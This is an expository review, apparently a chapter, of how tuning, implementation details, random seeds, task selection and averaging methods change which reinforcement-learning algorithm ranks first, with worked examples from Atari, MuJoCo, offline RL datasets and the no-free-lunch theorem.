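A slow simulator can reverse the result again. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), most of the training time was spent simulating a human body. TD3 and SAC converged in about 12 hours, while PPO took 36 to 48. The PPO runner was also slower, covering about 60 metres in 10 seconds, compared with about 100 for the others.

A run can finish sooner yet use more computation. Evolution strategies solved Humanoid in 11 hours using 198 core-hours, and in 10 minutes using 240 core-hours.

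### Tuning for the task

The first comparison on Atari 100k depended on tuning. Castro (2025) recounts in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that the benchmark's creators reported that their model-based agent, SimPLe, beat Rainbow. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for the smaller budget, and it beat SimPLe. The retuned version, DER (data-efficient Rainbow), updates its network after every step instead of every fourth step, and sums ten rewards before bootstrapping instead of three.

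Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested how far hyperparameter choices carry over. They trained DER and a version of DrQ on the 26 games, varying 12 kinds of hyperparameter across about 108,000 runs. The best settings for one agent mostly suited the other, but they mostly did not carry over from 100,000 steps to 40 million frames, or from one game to another.

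For example, the DrQ agent at 40 million frames did best with a batch size of 4 on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest, but 4 was the worst size tested on almost every other game. For DER, a discount factor of 0.99 was best on 12 games, including Frostbite and Kangaroo, but worst on Private Eye.

These effects can be large. In Gopher, bootstrapping after one reward instead of ten raised DER's score about 28-fold. Reducing the batch size from 32 to 4 and lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 each raised it 4.5-fold. An algorithm that scored ten times as much as DER with DER's standard settings would therefore lose to DER with one-step bootstrapping.

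Obando-Ceron and colleagues summarise consistency with a score based on the gap between each setting's best and worst rank. That gap tends to be wider across 26 games than across two agents or two budgets because there are more ranks to compare, so the score probably exaggerates how much more the game matters than the agent or budget. The examples above don't depend on this score.

Tuning each task separately can also change which algorithm looks best. Suppose algorithms A and B have these scores:

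| Algorithm and setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, setting 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| A, setting 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| B, either setting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

If each algorithm must use one setting for both tasks, B wins with an average score of 0.80 to A's 0.65. If researchers may choose a setting for each task, A wins with 0.95 to B's 0.80. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, call the difference between an algorithm's two averages its sensitivity, which here is 0.30 for A and 0 for B.

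Adkins and colleagues measured how sensitive PPO and six variants were to their settings on five simulated robot tasks. They tested 625 combinations of settings for each algorithm on each task and ran each combination 200 times, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. Three variants rescaled the advantages before updating the policy. All three scored higher than plain PPO when tuned for each task, but they were also more sensitive to their settings.

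For two of these variants, sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score did, so they did worse than plain PPO when a single setting was used for all five tasks. The ranking therefore depended on how much tuning the comparison allowed, even though the tasks were quite similar.

Researchers can't solve this by always tuning the same few settings, because the most important ones often change between control tasks, according to *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026).

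### Differences hidden in the code

Some choices don't appear in an algorithm's description. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) investigated why PPO had outperformed its predecessor, TRPO. PPO limits how far each update can change an action's probability, and this was the usual explanation for its advantage. But the standard PPO code contained at least nine other refinements, such as rescaling rewards and observations, lowering the learning rate during training and choosing the starting weights differently.

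They tested both algorithms with and without these refinements, training at least 80 agents for each average:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with refinements | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with refinements | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Standard PPO outscores plain TRPO by 470 points on Hopper. When both algorithms use standard PPO's refinements, the lead shrinks to 47 points and the confidence intervals overlap. On Humanoid, PPO leads when neither algorithm has the refinements, but TRPO leads when both do.

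The test slightly favoured the refined TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for TRPO's best combination of refinements but used PPO's standard one. It also compared two closely related policy-gradient methods, and code details could matter less between algorithms as different as Q-learning and evolution strategies.

Software defaults can change the task. Castro points out that some popular Atari libraries end a training episode whenever the player loses a life, while others end it only when the game is over. Two researchers who both report results for "DQN on Atari" may therefore have trained it under different rules, and changing this option had a large effect on DQN.

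### How much luck can do

A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In deep reinforcement learning, it affects the network's starting weights, the agent's exploratory moves and the order of the training data. Small differences between runs can grow, because a lucky early reward changes what the agent does next and therefore what data it learns from.

Henderson and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018) showed that results can change with the random seed and implementation details (summarised in *Memory or a Clock?*, 2026). Comparisons based on a few runs are therefore unreliable.

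Suppose an algorithm scores 1,000 in half of its runs and 0 in the rest. If two researchers each run it three times, their averages will differ 69% of the time, and in 22% of cases one average will be at least 667 points higher. Researchers who compare two equally good algorithms this way might therefore report a large improvement that is due only to chance.

The same problem affects tallies of wins. In the 13-game comparison, A3C won 4 games, and DQN, evolution strategies and the genetic algorithm won 3 each. Four equally good algorithms would average 13/4 = 3.25 wins each, so these counts don't by themselves show that each algorithm has its own specialities.

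Chance alone usually produces a less even split of wins than 4, 3, 3 and 3. If four algorithms each have a one-in-four chance of winning each of 13 games, that split happens, in any order, only 7% of the time, and at least one algorithm wins five or more games about 74% of the time. But an even split doesn't rule out specialisation, because four specialised algorithms would also produce one if each were best at a similar number of games.

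Repeating the experiment with new seeds would help show whether the wins were luck. If they were, the same algorithm would win a given game both times with probability 1/4, so about three of the 13 games would have the same winner twice. Eight or more would have the same winner twice only 0.6% of the time.

Smaller gaps between methods take more seeds to confirm. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that, given the variation in its own language-model experiments, confirming a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per method, and confirming a gain of 2 points takes 99. These figures are consistent with a standard deviation between seeds of about 5 points. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of seeds.

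Many studies use few training runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, found that 38 did not discuss multiple runs. It recommends at least five, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues examined how to compare algorithms when only a few runs are feasible. They recommended reporting intervals instead of single averages, and using summaries such as the interquartile mean that a few extreme scores can't dominate.

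DrQ was re-run with a different number of seeds. According to Korkmaz, DrQ's original paper reported an 82% improvement over DER. That published score is only 11% higher than the score of dueling DQN, the algorithm DrQ is built on, and dueling DQN's score is 15% higher than DrQ's in the re-run. DrQ's score was therefore about a fifth lower in the re-run than in the original paper. Chance is one possible reason, though the re-run also used a new implementation.

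Seed variation isn't always large. On four goal-reaching tasks learned from fixed data, *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports average variances that correspond to standard deviations of about 3 to 7 percentage points. This variation was too small to explain the main differences between the methods.

### Which gaps survive

A gap is unlikely to be luck if it is large compared with the variation between seeds and reappears in new runs. A simple check is whether every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other. For two equally good algorithms with five runs each, this happens in 2 out of 252 cases, or 0.8% of the time. With three runs each, it happens 10% of the time, which is too often for the check to be convincing.

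Even this check can mislead when there are many comparisons. Comparing each pair of four algorithms on 13 games gives 78 comparisons. With three runs per algorithm on each game, every run of one algorithm would outscore every run of the other by luck alone in about eight of these comparisons. With five runs, that would happen in fewer than one on average.

Passing this test shows that two configured agents differ, but their settings or budgets may still be the reason. Results from earlier sections fall into several groups:

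| Result | Likely to be chance? | Effect of tuning or implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm 476, DQN 473 on Gravitar | Quite possibly | Unknown |
| Evolution strategies 148, A3C 13,752 on Q*bert | Can't tell from one published score each | A rebuilt version of evolution strategies reached 12,775 |
| Evolution strategies 11,200, A3C 94 on Kangaroo | No | A newer policy-gradient agent, PPO, scored 9,912 |
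| Random search 362, standard deep methods about 100 on Swimmer | No | A longer discount horizon raised four standard methods above 300 |
| DreamerV3 ahead of MR.Q on Asterix | No, the intervals from ten runs each are far apart | Unknown |
| TD-MPC2 657 with its planner, 367 without | Unlikely | The trained agents were the same |

Most of the 93-fold gap on Q*bert disappeared in the rebuilt version's best run, so a gap's size alone isn't enough to show that it is real. The gaps on Kangaroo and Swimmer were real, but they weren't evidence of a fixed weakness in policy gradients or in deep reinforcement learning.

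A very lopsided tally can still be good evidence. Among the BRIDGE tasks where random play was misleading, there were 17 that only DQN solved and none that only PPO solved. If each of those 17 tasks had been equally likely to favor either algorithm, the chance of a split this one-sided would be about 1 in 65,000. The real odds are less extreme because some tasks are versions of the same game. Tuning could also explain part of DQN's lead.

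Different agents therefore win on different tasks, even after allowing for chance. But most of the 2017 Atari wins show only that one implementation beat others with particular settings and budgets. The evidence about methods is stronger when researchers change one component, as when they switched off TD-MPC2's planner or added a replay memory to PQN, because the two agents then share most of the other choices that could explain a difference in their scores.

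## Can the choice of tasks and averaging method change the winner?

The choice of tasks and the averaging method can each change which algorithm ranks first. In the 13-game Atari comparison from 2017, each of the four trained methods ranks first under at least one common way of summarizing the same scores. Larger sets of tasks give more stable rankings, but researchers disagree about whether to use more tasks, choose a few carefully, or stop ranking algorithms overall.

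### Four winners from one table

Such and colleagues compared DQN, ES, A3C and a GA, partly using scores from earlier papers. If we take those scores at face value and use the GA's results after 1 billion frames, A3C has four first places and the others have three each.

But A3C also came last on five games, which a count of first places ignores. Averaging each method's rank takes every game into account:

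| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | **31/13 = 2.38** |
| A3C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 32/13 = 2.46 |
| ES | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 33/13 = 2.54 |
| GA | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 34/13 = 2.62 |

DQN ranks first on 3 of the 13 games, second on 4, third on 4 and fourth on 2. Its ranks add up to 31, which gives it the best average. Compared with each rival separately, it also scores higher on 7 games. But dropping just Kangaroo, where DQN came second and A3C last, puts A3C ahead with a mean rank of 28/12 = 2.33, against 29/12 = 2.42 for DQN.

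Averaging the raw scores makes ES the winner, with 98,289 against 73,849 for A3C, 22,966 for DQN and 7,005 for the GA. Atlantis, a game with very large scores, accounts for 1,267,410 of the 1,277,755 points ES scored across the 13 games. Without Atlantis, ES drops from first to last with an average of 862, while A3C leads with 4,079, followed by DQN with 1,547 and the GA with 1,233.

Human-normalised scores, which are meant to put the games on a common scale, don't solve this problem. *Agent57* (2020) lists the usual reference scores, which for Atlantis are 12,850 for random play and 29,028 for a human. The normalised ES score is therefore (1,267,410 − 12,850)/(29,028 − 12,850), or about 77.5, where the human reference is 1. The average over the 13 games is 6.6, and Atlantis alone contributes 6.0 of that.

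The GA has the lowest normalised mean, but it wins on three summaries that limit the influence of extreme scores:

| Summary of human-normalised scores | DQN | ES | A3C | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.32 | **6.63** | 5.52 | 0.77 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | **0.67** |
| Interquartile mean | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.50 | **0.53** |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.63 | **0.48** |

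The GA seldom scored far above the human reference, but it reached two thirds of that score on seven games, while each of the other methods did so on four.

### What each summary leaves out

The median is the middle score, here the seventh of 13. It ignores how high the best scores are and how low the worst ones are. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an agent could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median. The median can also depend heavily on one game, as the GA's does on Zaxxon. If the GA had scored zero there, its median would have been 0.20, and DQN would have led.

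The interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, which here means three at each end. This helps the GA by dropping its scores on Seaquest, Asteroids and Enduro, which are all 7% of the human reference or less. With only 13 scores, though, one game can still have a large effect. Asterix supplies about three quarters of A3C's IQM.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend pooling the scores from every run on every task, then dropping the highest and lowest quarters and averaging the rest to get the interquartile mean (IQM). Five runs on 55 games would leave about 138 scores to average, so researchers need fewer runs to detect a given improvement with the IQM than with the median.

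The optimality gap is the average amount by which an agent falls short of a target, usually the human reference:

average of max(1 − score, 0)

An agent gets no credit for exceeding the target, so A3C's 55.5 on Atlantis counts the same as a score of 1. This makes sense if the aim is to reach human level on as many games as possible. But the winner can depend on the target. If the target in the 13-game comparison is twice the human reference, DQN wins with the smallest gap, 1.28, followed by A3C at 1.32 and ES and the GA at 1.38 each.

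The order also changed with the summary statistic when Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed eight agents trained on a larger benchmark of 55 Atari games. DreamerV2 and M-IQN had high means partly because each scored more than 50 times the human reference on James Bond. Some newer agents ranked lower on the optimality gap than on the median or IQM, apparently because they did worse on games where agents were still below human level.

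A performance profile, which plots the share of runs that score above each threshold, can show why two summaries disagree. IQN had a larger share of runs than Rainbow at thresholds of at least twice the human reference score, while Rainbow did better at lower thresholds. Which algorithm is better depends on which scores matter to the user.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the probability that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, this probability was only 50–70% for several published improvements. But it doesn't reflect the size of the difference, so an algorithm that is 1% better on every task gets the same score as one that is twice as good on every task.

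Sometimes the same agent wins on every summary statistic. *SUN*, a 2026 paper on exploration, compares agents using the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap, and one version of its method comes first on all four. Lower rankings can still change. The paper reports that another version came second on the IQM but fifth on one median, because some of its runs failed on the two hardest mazes.

### Treating games as voters

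Agents can also be compared without converting scores to a common scale. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each game as a voter that ranks the agents, then combines the rankings with a voting rule. In the 13-game comparison, A3C wins under plurality voting, which counts first places, but DQN wins under the Borda count, which is equivalent to averaging ranks. DQN is also the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other method head to head.

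Under some rules, adding a nearly identical agent can change the result. Suppose the 13-game comparison also included a copy of A3C that always finished one place behind it. On the six games where A3C beat DQN, the copy would push DQN down one more place, raising the sum of DQN's ranks from 31 to 37. A3C's sum would stay at 32, so A3C would win on mean rank, even though the original scores were unchanged and DQN would still win every head-to-head comparison.

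This matters because Atari comparisons often include several variants of DQN. Lanctot and colleagues therefore want a rule that isn't affected by copies and always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. They also want the rule to be consistent, so that if it picks the same winner on two separate sets of games, it picks that winner on the combined set too.

Maximal lotteries can guarantee both this last property and the choice of a Condorcet winner, which no deterministic rule can do. They can because they give each agent a probability of being chosen instead of always choosing one. In the 13-game comparison, DQN would get a probability of 1.

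Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to eight agents on 54 Atari games. No two games produced the same ranking of the agents, but Rainbow came first under every rule. A3C, the only policy-gradient method, ranged from second under plurality voting to fifth under the Borda count. The other seven agents, all related to DQN, stayed in the same relative order.

Unlike voting, Nash averaging treats evaluation as a contest between a player who chooses agents and an opponent who chooses games to make those agents look bad. On the 54 Atari games, it gave all the weight to four games and produced a four-way tie. Adding a random player and a human to the comparison changed which games received weight, replacing three of the four.

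*Nash without Numbers* (2026) applies the adversarial idea without scores, instead giving each agent one of four grades on each game. Rainbow is the strongest agent even when the opponent chooses the mix of games.

Voting, however, ignores the size of each win. In the 13-game comparison, A3C beats the GA seven games to six, but it wins Amidar by only 264 to 263. Two more points for the GA in that game would put it ahead seven to six.

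### 162,864 policies trained on fixed data

A much larger experiment varied both the tasks and how the scores were summarised. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues trained 162,864 policies on 114 datasets of recorded behaviour, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Half the datasets are for continuous control and half are for Atari. The agents learn only from the recordings, without trying actions of their own.

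The ten algorithms take several approaches:

- Behaviour cloning (BC) learns to copy the recorded actions, and BCP copies only the better episodes.
- ACT, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy learn to imitate short sequences of actions.
- Decision Transformer (DT) predicts the actions that fit a requested return.
- BCQ, CQL, IQL and ReBRAC learn values from the data, with safeguards against errors on actions that the data don't cover.

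All ten algorithms ran on continuous-control tasks, but only BC, BCP, BCQ, CQL and DT ran on Atari. On the normalised scale, 0 is random play and 1 is the average return in the dataset.

Omi and colleagues tried about 200 settings for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. In continuous control, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher who stopped tuning once the scores levelled off could therefore report the wrong order. On Atari, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 settings, while the best scores kept rising.

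Tuning also reversed a comparison that used the original authors' code. On 49 datasets, BCQ was ahead of IQL with published or similar settings, but IQL was ahead after tuning. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of cases, although the two kinds of variation were similar among the best quarter of settings.

For people who can't do this much tuning, Omi and colleagues derived better defaults by taking the median of each numerical setting from the best trials on other environments. On 25 environments left out of this calculation, the new defaults raised the IQM from 0.47 to 0.70, while full tuning raised it to 0.93.

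### Different leaders for different data

ACT came first overall in continuous control and BCP came first on Atari, but the overall result in continuous control conceals large differences between collections:

| Collection | Task | Datasets | Highest IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot through a maze | 6 | ACT |
| Kitchen | Operate appliances with a robot arm | 3 | ACT |
| PointMaze | Steer a point through a maze | 8 | BCQ |
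| Adroit | Use tools and objects with a robot hand | 12 | DT |
| MuJoCo | Move and balance simulated bodies | 28 | IQL |

The choice of summary metric matters here too. ACT has the lowest optimality gap on MuJoCo, and DT has the lowest in Kitchen, where it matches or exceeds the dataset's average return on all three tasks.

The winner also depends on who or what produced the data. ACT did best on human demonstrations, IQL on data from agents trained by reinforcement learning, BCQ on data from scripted controllers, and DT on data produced partly by cloned policies. The rankings for most pairs of data sources had little in common. On average, the rankings for two sources agreed on the order of about 58% of algorithm pairs. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50%, and rankings for random groups of datasets of the same sizes agreed on 63%.

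CQL had the most striking reversal, coming last of ten in continuous control but third of five on Atari. It scored 0.91 on Atari, ahead of DT (0.84) and BCQ (0.05), both of which had beaten it in continuous control, so the smaller number of competitors doesn't explain the change. Omi and colleagues ran the original CQL code on their continuous-control datasets and got similar results to their own version, so a simple coding error is unlikely to be the cause.

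BCP may have won on Atari partly because all the recordings came from well-trained PPO agents, so an algorithm could do well just by copying them. A mix of good and bad play would give value learning more room to improve on the recorded play.

### How often a smaller benchmark changes the winner

Omi and colleagues then drew 2,000 random subsets of the 57 continuous-control datasets at each of four sizes. They counted how often a subset put an algorithm other than ACT first on both the IQM and the optimality gap:

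| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.45% |

With 25 datasets, the figure was about 10%. These figures probably understate how much independent benchmarks disagree, because each subset is compared with a full set that includes it. A subset of 20, for example, contains 35% of the full benchmark.

Choosing datasets deliberately makes the problem worse. Searching through the random subsets, Omi and colleagues found sets of 10 to 12 datasets on which ACT, DT or BCQ clearly ranked first. Benchmarks of this size are not unusual, since the original Decision Transformer paper used 12 datasets for continuous control. Readers can't tell from the final ranking whether researchers chose the tasks before or after seeing the results.

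These experiments cover offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning. They don't include PPO, evolution strategies or MuZero as competitors, and none of the algorithms has to explore. They are strong evidence that rankings can depend on the choice of tasks, but they can't show which family of algorithms is best when agents collect their own experience.

### Recommending an algorithm for a new dataset

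If different algorithms suit different data, a program might be able to predict which ones to try. Omi and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each algorithm's score from properties of the dataset. The properties included episode length, number of action dimensions, reward type and data source. The program recommends the three algorithms with the highest predicted scores.

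They tested it on held-out environments, leaving out all versions of an environment together. This test is stricter than the one Bontrager and colleagues used for their rule for choosing GVGAI agents.

The three recommendations included the best algorithm for 36 of the 57 datasets, while a fixed recommendation of the three algorithms with the highest average scores included it for 27. The best of the three recommendations scored an average of 0.03 below the best algorithm on the normalised scale, compared with 0.09 for the best of the fixed three.

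The source of the data was the most useful property, so Omi and colleagues also tested the program on sources missing from its training data. Its recommendations still included the best algorithm in 64% of cases, compared with 32% for the fixed recommendations, but this test used only 25 datasets.

The recommender shows that task properties give some indication of which algorithm to choose. It can't choose an online algorithm without new training data, because several of its inputs describe recordings that an online learner doesn't have at the start.

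### More tasks, fewer tasks or no ranking?

Omi and colleagues recommend using as many tasks as practical, listing all of them and reporting different kinds of data separately. Their results on subsets of tasks support this, but large benchmarks require a lot of computation. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games would take over 1,000 GPU-days.

Adding more tasks also doesn't correct an unbalanced selection. Nearly half the continuous-control datasets in JumpStart come from MuJoCo. Adding more MuJoCo datasets would make the ranking steadier, but the ranking would reflect MuJoCo even more.

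Researchers can save compute by testing on a few tasks that predict the result on the full benchmark. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, collected published scores for 62 algorithms and searched for the five games that best predicted an algorithm's median score over 57 games, using a linear formula on the logarithms of the normalised scores. The selected games were Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert.

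The estimates are typically within about 10% of the true median. A formula based on the seven games from the original DQN paper has an error of about 39%, so the choice of games matters more than how many there are. A small subset can work because scores on many Atari games rise and fall together. Scores on the five games explain 71.5% of the variation in log scores across the full set.

An error of 10% is still too large to rank algorithms with similar scores. IQN's true median is 237% and Rainbow's is 227%, but Atari-5 estimates them at 215% and 225%, which reverses their order.

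Any subset that leaves out games can miss a difference between algorithms. Aitchison and colleagues prove this with an example. If two algorithms have the same scores on every game except one that the subset leaves out, the subset can't show which is better. This matters in practice for hard exploration games. Most algorithms score close to zero on them, so scores on these games predict the median poorly, and a method that improved only on them would have little or no gain in its Atari-5 score.

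Small subsets have had mixed success in other fields. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) found that carefully chosen subsets generally preserved rankings better than random ones in time-series classification and language processing, but were much less reliable for recommender systems. *Metritocracy* (2025) recommends periodically choosing the subset again as new methods appear, and warns that the subset will inherit any bias in the full benchmark.

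Castro objects to Atari-5 for a different reason, which is that it still reduces an algorithm's performance to one overall score. In Castro's comparison of DQN and Rainbow, the ranking changed dramatically with the choice of games. Castro argues that researchers should instead study where an algorithm improves, what those games have in common and whether the improvement holds when the hyperparameters change. Most research on Atari is meant to find methods that work elsewhere, and an average score is little help in predicting when they will.

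This is a good argument for research into how algorithms work, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose an algorithm for a new task they know little about. In that case, an average over similar tasks is a reasonable starting point. Omi and colleagues recommend using the overall ranking when their program has too little information.

Studying each task separately also makes chance more of a problem, because each conclusion rests on only a few runs. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) illustrate this problem in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*. They trained the same PPO agent on five simulated four-legged robots using 14 curricula (methods for choosing the training terrain). They reported a top group for each robot and set of test terrains rather than pooling the rankings. Each group contained the best curriculum and any that were not significantly worse.

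No curriculum was in every top group. On one robot, a curriculum with an average success rate of 70.3% made the top group, while another with 90.2% did not. The first curriculum's results varied so much (a standard deviation of 26.4 points over five runs) that the test could not show it was worse than the best. The second was only one point behind the best, but its results were so consistent that the difference was statistically significant.

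Researchers can avoid choosing between these remedies by publishing every run's score on every task, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend. Readers can then calculate the average that suits their purpose, leave out irrelevant tasks, or examine a single game.

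## Can one algorithm be best everywhere?

No algorithm tested so far is best everywhere. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, none can be if every mathematically possible problem counts equally. Real tasks are far more regular than most of those problems, so one algorithm could still do well on most real tasks. DreamerV3 and MR.Q are strong candidates because each keeps the same settings across very different tasks, but each clearly loses to other algorithms on some of them.

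### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied problems in which an algorithm searches a finite set of options for one with a good value. A problem is any function f that gives each option a value from another finite set. An algorithm is a rule that looks at the options tried so far and their values, then picks an untried option. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of tries m and any sequence of values d, the theorem states that

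Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over every possible f, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a finds exactly the values d in its first m tries. Averaged over all problems, a clever search therefore finds good values no more often than random guessing.

A game with three boxes is small enough to check by hand. Each box, A, B or C, is either empty or holds one coin, and the player may open two. One player always opens A and then B. A more flexible player opens C first, then opens B if C held a coin and A if it didn't. There are eight possible arrangements:

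| Boxes with a coin | Coins found by the fixed player | Coins found by the flexible player |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | **1** | 0 |
| C | 0 | **1** |
| A and B | **2** | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | **2** |
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 |
| *Average* | *1* | *1* |

Each player does better on two arrangements, and they tie on the other four. Responding to what is in C doesn't help the flexible player, because A and B each hold a coin in exactly two of the four arrangements that have a coin in C.

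Now suppose coins tend to be next to each other, so two arrangements never occur: a coin in B alone, and coins in A and C but not B. The fixed player still averages 1 over the remaining six arrangements, while the flexible player averages 7/6, or about 1.17. A coin in C now makes a coin in B more likely than one in A, and the flexible player's rule happens to fit this pattern. On the two excluded arrangements, the same rule averages only 0.5, against 1 for the fixed player.

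### Why the theorem doesn't settle the question

Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms perform equally on a set of problems if and only if the problems are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if, for each problem in it, the set also contains every problem made by moving the same values to different options. The six arrangements above are not closed under permutation, because they include a single coin in A but not a single coin in B.

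Closed sets are rare. In the three-box game, 15 of the 255 possible sets of arrangements are closed, and with ten boxes the share falls to about 1 in 10³⁰⁵. Igel and Toussaint also conclude that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to form closed sets.

The rarity of problem sets that meet the theorem's conditions doesn't alone prove that the theorem doesn't apply to real tasks, because nobody draws real tasks at random from all possible sets. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) makes this objection to a similar argument about problems with unequal probabilities. For such problems, algorithms perform equally well on average only if every rearrangement of a problem is as likely as the original.

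Ashlock, Pérez-Liébana and Saunders (2017) argue in *General video game playing escapes the no free lunch theorem* that the theorem doesn't apply to games of the kind used in GVGAI. This is plausible given how people write such games. Shuffling the scores among all possible policies would usually produce a game in which pressing a button one frame later changed the result unpredictably. Describing that game would require listing every policy's score, whereas a GVGAI game is a short set of rules. The games people can write therefore don't include all the shuffled versions.

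The explainer site AISafety.info similarly argues that a general-purpose AI has to work in only one universe, and that ours has a lot of structure to exploit.

However, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) stresses that showing real problems are unevenly distributed doesn't by itself indicate which algorithm to use. In the box game, for example, the flexible player's rule helps if coins cluster but hurts if they are spread apart.

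The theorem also applies more directly to some families of reinforcement learning than to others. Random search and genetic algorithms judge a policy by its total score, so they do little more than try policies and compare scores. Wolpert and Macready leave out methods such as branch and bound, which use the costs of partly finished solutions. Q-learning resembles these excluded methods because it uses the reward from each step. The theorem's basic lesson still applies to Q-learning, because if the values of different states were unrelated, a network couldn't generalise from the states it had seen to new ones.

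Self-play, which AlphaZero uses, is an exception to the theorem. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready extended their framework beyond ordinary optimisation and found that some ways of producing a champion are better than others even across all possible games.

Suppose, for example, that there are two strategies and two opponents, and each of the four pairings is a certain win or a certain loss. The learner watches two matches, then picks a champion that has to beat both opponents. If it tests one strategy against both opponents and picks the other unless the first wins twice, it succeeds in 7 of the 16 possible combinations of wins and losses. If it tests each strategy once against the same opponent and picks a winner, it succeeds in only 6.

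### Three different claims

When researchers describe an algorithm as general or superior, they could mean any of these:

- **It is best on every task.** A single clear loss disproves this.
- **It is best on average over a stated suite.** This can be true even if the algorithm loses on many of the tasks, but it depends on the suite, the budget and the averaging method.
- **It is good enough on every task without retuning.** The algorithm doesn't have to win anything, but someone has to say beforehand what score is good enough.

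Suppose algorithm A scores 80 on each of ten tasks, while B scores 100 on nine and 0 on the tenth. Neither is best on every task. B has the higher average, 90 against 80, but if a score of 70 is good enough, only A is good enough on all ten.

### DreamerV3 and MR.Q on four suites

In the 2025 *Nature* version of their paper, Hafner and colleagues used one configuration of DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks. This mainly supports the claim that it works without retuning. Fujimoto and colleagues then compared DreamerV3 with MR.Q, PPO, TD-MPC2 and several specialists on up to 118 environments in four suites. They used the same settings for MR.Q throughout.

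The specialists in the table are TD7, a successor to TD3 designed around the Gym tasks; DrQ-v2, an actor-critic method for learning control from images; and Rainbow. Gym scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and TD3 is 1, control scores have a maximum of 1,000, and Atari scores are human-normalised. Each score is an average over the suite, and the highest is in bold.

| Suite | Tasks | Specialist | PPO | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 | MR.Q |
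|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 5 | **1.57** (TD7) | 0.45 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 1.46 |
| DeepMind Control, sensor readings | 28 | 566 (TD7) | 254 | 783 | 530 | **835** |
| DeepMind Control, images | 28 | 510 (DrQ-v2) | 110 | 492 | 463 | **602** |
| Atari | 57 | 1.08 (Rainbow) | −0.09 | – | **3.74** | 2.54 |

Each result comes from ten runs per task. Training was fairly short, at 1 million steps in Gym, 500,000 in DeepMind Control and 10 million frames in Atari. With this much training, MR.Q has the best average on both versions of DeepMind Control and DreamerV3 has the best on Atari, but neither leads in Gym.

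Although DreamerV3 leads the Atari suite, MR.Q has a higher average score on at least 15 of the 57 games, and some of the gaps are large. MR.Q scores 1,845 to DreamerV3's 476 on Enduro and 53,826 to 22,345 on Video Pinball, and the confidence intervals are far apart in both games. MR.Q also loses some tasks in DeepMind Control, a suite it leads. On the one-legged hopping task, it scores 251 from sensor readings, while TD-MPC2 scores 425. Even PPO, which has the lowest average in every suite, has a higher average than MR.Q, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on Gym's Hopper, although its confidence interval overlaps with each of theirs.

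DreamerV3 fails badly on some tasks and loses narrowly on others. When given sensor readings as input, it scores 22 or less out of 1,000 on all seven tasks with a simulated dog or humanoid, while MR.Q scores between 200 and 967. These seven tasks account for 58% of the gap between the two algorithms' average scores across all 28 tasks. On the other 21, DreamerV3 averages 704 and MR.Q averages 873.

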